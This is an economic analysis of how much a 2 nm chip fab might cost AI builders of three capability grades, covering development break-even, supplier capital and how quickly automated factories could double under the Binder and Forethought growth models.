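Companies also build equipment to last, because at today's interest rates durable machines are cheaper in the long run. This would change if the economy doubled every year. Discounted at that growth rate, a machine that earns the same amount each year for 30 years would provide about 97% of its value in the first five, so a designer could save money on any part that lasts longer than that. Binder thinks a 10% cut in capital per unit of output is probably conservative. The larger cuts in the model rely on rough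 limits for each type of equipment, which the AI model Claude estimated without measurements. Fabs may have less to gain than most factories, since much of a scanner's cost goes toward accuracy rather than long life.

Better management could help as well. In a typical industry, a plant in the top tenth gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close roughly a third of that gap. But TSMC's fabs are presumably near the top already.

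The $28 billion fab may also be larger or more advanced than the builder needs. New 28 nm capacity in Asia has cost $72,000 to $93,000 per monthly wafer start, compared with $560,000 at 2 nm. If an AI needed only 5,000 wafers a month of simple chips for robots and power equipment, a 28 nm fab might cost around $450 million, or somewhat more because some machines would sit idle in such a small fab.

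This doesn't help an AI that needs computing power. If a 2 nm wafer can do 20 times as much computing as a 28 nm wafer, the older capacity would cost roughly three times as much for the same amount of computing, and the chips would use more electricity.

### What an isolated builder would have to add

An AI that couldn't buy from suppliers would need their factories too. We can roughly estimate their cost from figures for all of American manufacturing. Manufacturers added $2.68 trillion of value in 2022, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025). They held $5.46 trillion of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. That is about $2 of assets for each dollar of annual value added.

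A company's value added is its sales minus the materials and services it buys from others. The value added by all the companies in a supply chain, from the mine to the final assembly plant, adds up to the product's price. So if chip equipment suppliers have the typical ratio of about $2 of assets per dollar of annual value added, the companies in a supply chain that could make a fab's $22.4 billion of machines in one year would own about $46 billion of assets.

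A builder willing to wait five years might need only $9 billion of assets, but it would have to make every plant a fifth of the size, which often wouldn't be possible. A workshop for EUV mirrors, for example, needs its measuring instruments whether it makes one mirror or fifty.

The builder would also have to replace the suppliers' past research. ASML spent about €23 billion on research from 2019 to 2025. If lithography accounts for 22% of spending on wafer-processing machines, and the other equipment makers spent the same share of their sales on research, together they spent about €105 billion, roughly four times the price of a fab. A chipmaker that buys one fab pays only about $3.2 billion toward this research through the price of its machines. An AI wouldn't need all the products that research produced, but it might need to repeat some of the work from earlier decades.

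The cost of lacking unwritten skill is harder to estimate. A fab building costs twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, partly because American builders have less practice, even though they are experienced professionals. An AI that had never polished a mirror could easily waste enough on its first attempts to more than double the cost.

Even an AI that can buy from suppliers might have to pay more than today's prices. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers once AI can run factories, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper.

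### Paying for the first fab

Suppose a cheaper kind of fab costs *F* to develop and *c* to build each time, while an ordinary fab costs *p*. The new design breaks even after

*n* = *F* ÷ (*p* − *c*)

fabs. The average cost of *n* new fabs, including development, is *c* + *F*/*n*.

The AI has to pay for development at today's prices, because its cheap machines don't exist yet. As an example, assume it spends:

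- $5 billion on a small pilot fab for experiments
- $15 billion on prototypes of 100 types of machine, at an average of $150 million each
- $3 billion on running the experiments for three years
- $7 billion on plants to make the new machines

These figures are guesses, and they count the AI's own engineering work as free. Development then costs $30 billion. If each new fab costs $2.8 billion, a tenth of today's price, the design breaks even with the second fab. Including development, one fab costs $32.8 billion, compared with $28 billion for an ordinary one, and two cost $35.6 billion, compared with $56 billion.

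| Development cost | Fabs needed to break even if copies are ten times cheaper | Average cost of ten | Fabs needed to break even if copies are half price | Average cost of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 1 | $3.1 billion | 1 | $14.3 billion |
| $30 billion | 2 | $5.8 billion | 3 | $17 billion |
| $100 billion | 4 | $12.8 billion | 8 | $24 billion |

A project as large as Terafab could easily justify even the most expensive development program, since $100 billion spread over 358 fabs adds less than $300 million to the cost of each. But a builder that wants a single fab would save only $25.2 billion with a design that is ten times cheaper, so it shouldn't spend more than that on developing one. If it needs only a tenth of a fab's capacity and can buy that at the usual price per wafer start, even $3 billion is too much to spend on development.

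An isolated AI can't buy an ordinary fab, so it has to pay for development whatever it builds. It would want the design with the lowest total cost for the first copy, which might well be a crude fab for an older node.

Few builders would start with $30 billion. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models an automated sector that reinvests everything it produces while the ordinary economy keeps investing in it. The same equation can describe an AI that runs simpler factories to save up for a fab. If its capital grows at a rate *g* and investors add *I* a year, it reaches *F* after

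*t* = ln(1 + *gF*/*I*) ÷ *g*

years. Suppose its capital doubles every year, which means a *g* of 0.69. With $1 billion a year from investors, it would have $30 billion after 4.4 years, instead of the 30 years it would take without any growth. With $5 billion a year, it would need 2.4 years instead of six. But these times depend on whether automated factories really could double every year.

### How fast automated factories could multiply

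*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates that in the first stage, when AI directs human workers and robots have not yet replaced them, output could rise about tenfold. The estimate multiplies a factor of two from making typical workers as productive as the best, three from running every company as well as the top ones, and two from moving office workers into manual jobs, which gives 12, rounded to 10. The first two factors may overlap, because good companies tend to have good workers. A reader argued that the estimate might instead be too low, because the best workers may be much further above average than it assumes.

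Very little of that gain would reduce a fab's capital cost. The machines are already busy most of the time, so better-directed staff couldn't get ten times as many wafers out of them.

For robots, the post estimates a doubling time of about a year, using today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour. One method divides the value of manufacturers' capital by the value they add in a year, which gives about two years. The post lists these amounts as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion. Official figures show they should be trillions, but the ratio is unaffected because both are wrong by the same factor. The post also prints the formula upside down, but its worked examples use the correct ratio.

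That figure leaves out compounding. If new capital starts producing immediately, the capital stock grows at a continuous rate of 49% a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.49, or 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take 1.7 years.

The $5.4 trillion also includes intellectual property, such as software and past research. American companies held $4.6 trillion of such property in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. Excluding manufacturers' share would shorten the doubling time, but only for a builder that already had the knowledge.

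Davidson and Hadshar get from two years to one or less mainly by assuming that AI control would make factories two to four times as productive. Their calculation ignores the cost of labour, but they think running the factories day and night would more than offset that omission.

### The cost of new factories and of haste

The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also finds that the number of robots could double within months as they paid for their own replacements, and adds that outside investment could make growth even faster.

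A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the manufacturer spreads that cost over ten years, each year's robots have to cover a tenth of it. If the number of robots doubled every year, each generation would need new factories, and the manufacturer would have to recover their cost within a year. The factory cost per robot would be ten times as high, or five times as high if the number doubled every two years.

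The effect on growth depends on how much of a robot's price goes towards the factory, which the post doesn't specify. If that share is *f*, the doubling time *T* in years satisfies

$240,000 × *T* = $100,000 × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × 10/*T*]

If 20% of the price goes towards the factory, doubling takes 1.1 years. At 50% it takes about 1.6 years, and even at 100% it takes only two. This agrees with the post's conclusion that the penalty stops mattering at around two years.

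The same problem affects estimates of what a fab would cost a fast-growing AI. ASML's prices reflect its ability to spread the cost of its factories and instruments over many years of sales. An AI that wanted to double its production of scanners every year would have to pay for new mirror workshops much sooner.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect a cost penalty for building quickly. If robots doubled every five months, new factories would have to be built within weeks, about 50 times faster than today. They think this would be very expensive and might not be possible without better technology. With both penalties, they estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then reduce this to a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than the first one. In most of the post they give a doubling time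 of about a year, but in the appendix they conclude that initial doublings would take "a few years".

Delays also limit how much a cheaper fab can speed up growth. In a simple model from *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, each dollar of capital produces *r* dollars of new capital a year, which takes *L* years to start working. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

With a delay of 18 months and an *r* of 0.7, capital doubles every 1.8 years. If the capital became ten times cheaper, *r* would rise to 7 and the doubling time would fall to seven months, so growth would be only three times as fast.

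### Objections to a one-year doubling

One reader of Forethought's post pointed out that mining companies typically take over ten years to explore a deposit and show that it is worth mining, then 1.8 years to plan the mine and 2.6 to build it. An author replied that slow construction doesn't have to limit growth, because robots that doubled every year could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That seems right for construction, but the builder would have to start the mines long before it needed the metal. The longer exploration stage would be a problem unless AI could shorten it or use known deposits.

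Another reader noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as it took to make. A factory that relied entirely on its own panels therefore couldn't double faster than that. Others replied that this is a limit of today's panels, not a law of physics. Duckweed also runs on sunlight and can double its mass in under two days.

The post's estimate also assumes that the robots' owners reinvest all their output. One of the post's authors acknowledged that doublings would take five times as long at today's reinvestment rate of about 20%. Binder's calculation is less sensitive to the reinvestment rate, partly because it starts from faster growth. In it, an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

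The economists Jones and Tonetti make a more general objection. In their model every task is essential, so total output stays limited even if some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts for free. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. His argument works better for tasks that most people can learn. If the remaining task were polishing EUV mirrors, few of the freed workers could do it well at first.

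In the discussion of Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a reader suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck to growth. Binder doubted it, because chip factories are a small part of the physical capital and builders could compensate for long delays by starting more factories. But Binder hadn't studied the question in detail and acknowledged that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector of the model.

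That is a serious gap because a table of what industries buy from each other counts a dollar of simple chips much like a dollar of advanced ones, so it can't show a shortage of EUV mirrors. Binder's later model does add delays for fabs, including 90 days to process an advanced wafer, which AI could cut to a third. But it doesn't model the supply of individual machines, which is central to the Samsung engineer's case for slow growth.

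Some readers thought Forethought was too cautious. Its post uses fruit flies and rats, whose numbers can double in days or weeks, to estimate how fast robots could eventually multiply, and calls this an upper bound. A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and an author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. The one-year estimate for the first robots depends much less on such comparisons. That estimate mainly describes a grade A builder, since the post doesn't assume superhuman AI.

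### Three builders, one $28 billion fab

The table below illustrates how the three grades of builder might change the cost of a 2 nm fab, and is not a forecast. Each range shows how many times cheaper a part of the fab might become per wafer start. The first number applies if things go badly and the second if they go well. The totals add up the reduced cost of each part but exclude development, so they apply to later copies of the fab.

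| Part of the fab | Cost today | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition machines | $10.1 billion | 1.2–2.5: better recipes; no supplier margins | 3–20: fewer steps; faster, simpler machines | 30–1,000: near-ideal machines; molecular assembly |
| Lithography machines | $5.6 billion | 1–2.2: today's price; production cost | 2–10: brighter light; cheaper optics | 20–1,000: very cheap scanners; no scanners |
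| Other machines | $6.7 billion | 1.2–2.5: better scheduling; no supplier margins | 3–20: less cleaning and inspection; simpler machines | 30–1,000: few errors; self-correcting processes |
| Building services | $3.7 billion | 1.3–2.5: better planning; robot labour | 2–8: sealed wafers; far fewer machines to supply | 10–1,000: little waste; tiny machinery |
| Structure and the rest of the building | $1.9 billion | 1.5–3: Taiwanese methods; robot labour | 2–6: simpler layout; much smaller building | 10–1,000: very light structure; almost no building |
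| **Total** | **$28 billion** | **$23.7–11.4 billion** | **$11.2–2.2 billion** | **$1.4 billion–$28 million** |
| **Overall reduction** | | **1.2–2.5 times** | **2.5–13 times** | **20–1,000 times** |

Grade A's result depends mostly on who owns the equipment makers. If the AI has to buy machines at market prices, its faster engineering saves less than a fifth of the total cost. Grade B's worst case costs about the same as grade A's best case, because only ordinary savings remain if its boldest designs fail.

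Grade B's best case requires several improvements at once. For etching and deposition, a 20-fold cost reduction could come from halving the number of steps, making each machine work 1.5 times as fast, removing the supplier's margin and cutting the machine's production cost to a third. Together these give 2 × 1.5 × 2.15 × 3, or about 19. Each seems possible for a much better engineer, but nobody has shown that all four could work together without lowering yield.

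The next table starts from grade B's best case and returns one part at a time to its worst case.

| Part that stays expensive | Total cost | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 billion | 13 times |
| Structure | $2.8 billion | 10 times |
| Building services | $3.6 billion | 7.9 times |
| Other machines | $4.1 billion | 6.9 times |
| Lithography machines | $4.4 billion | 6.3 times |
| Etching and deposition machines | $5 billion | 5.6 times |

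Within grade B, the assumption about etching and deposition machines matters more than any other, including the one about lithography. If all three kinds of machine stay at the low end, the total is $9.2 billion, still a third of today's cost. A grade B builder would probably gain most by reducing the number of steps, because that affects every row.

The figures for grade C are much weaker. Its worst case of $1.4 billion is about the same as the highest estimate for the fab's materials, so going much lower would probably require a lighter factory. The thousandfold reduction simply assumes that molecular manufacturing or something equally radical works.

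Development cost can matter more than any of these factors. If development costs $30 billion, grade B's best design costs $32.2 billion for a single fab, $5.2 billion each for ten and $2.5 billion each for a hundred.
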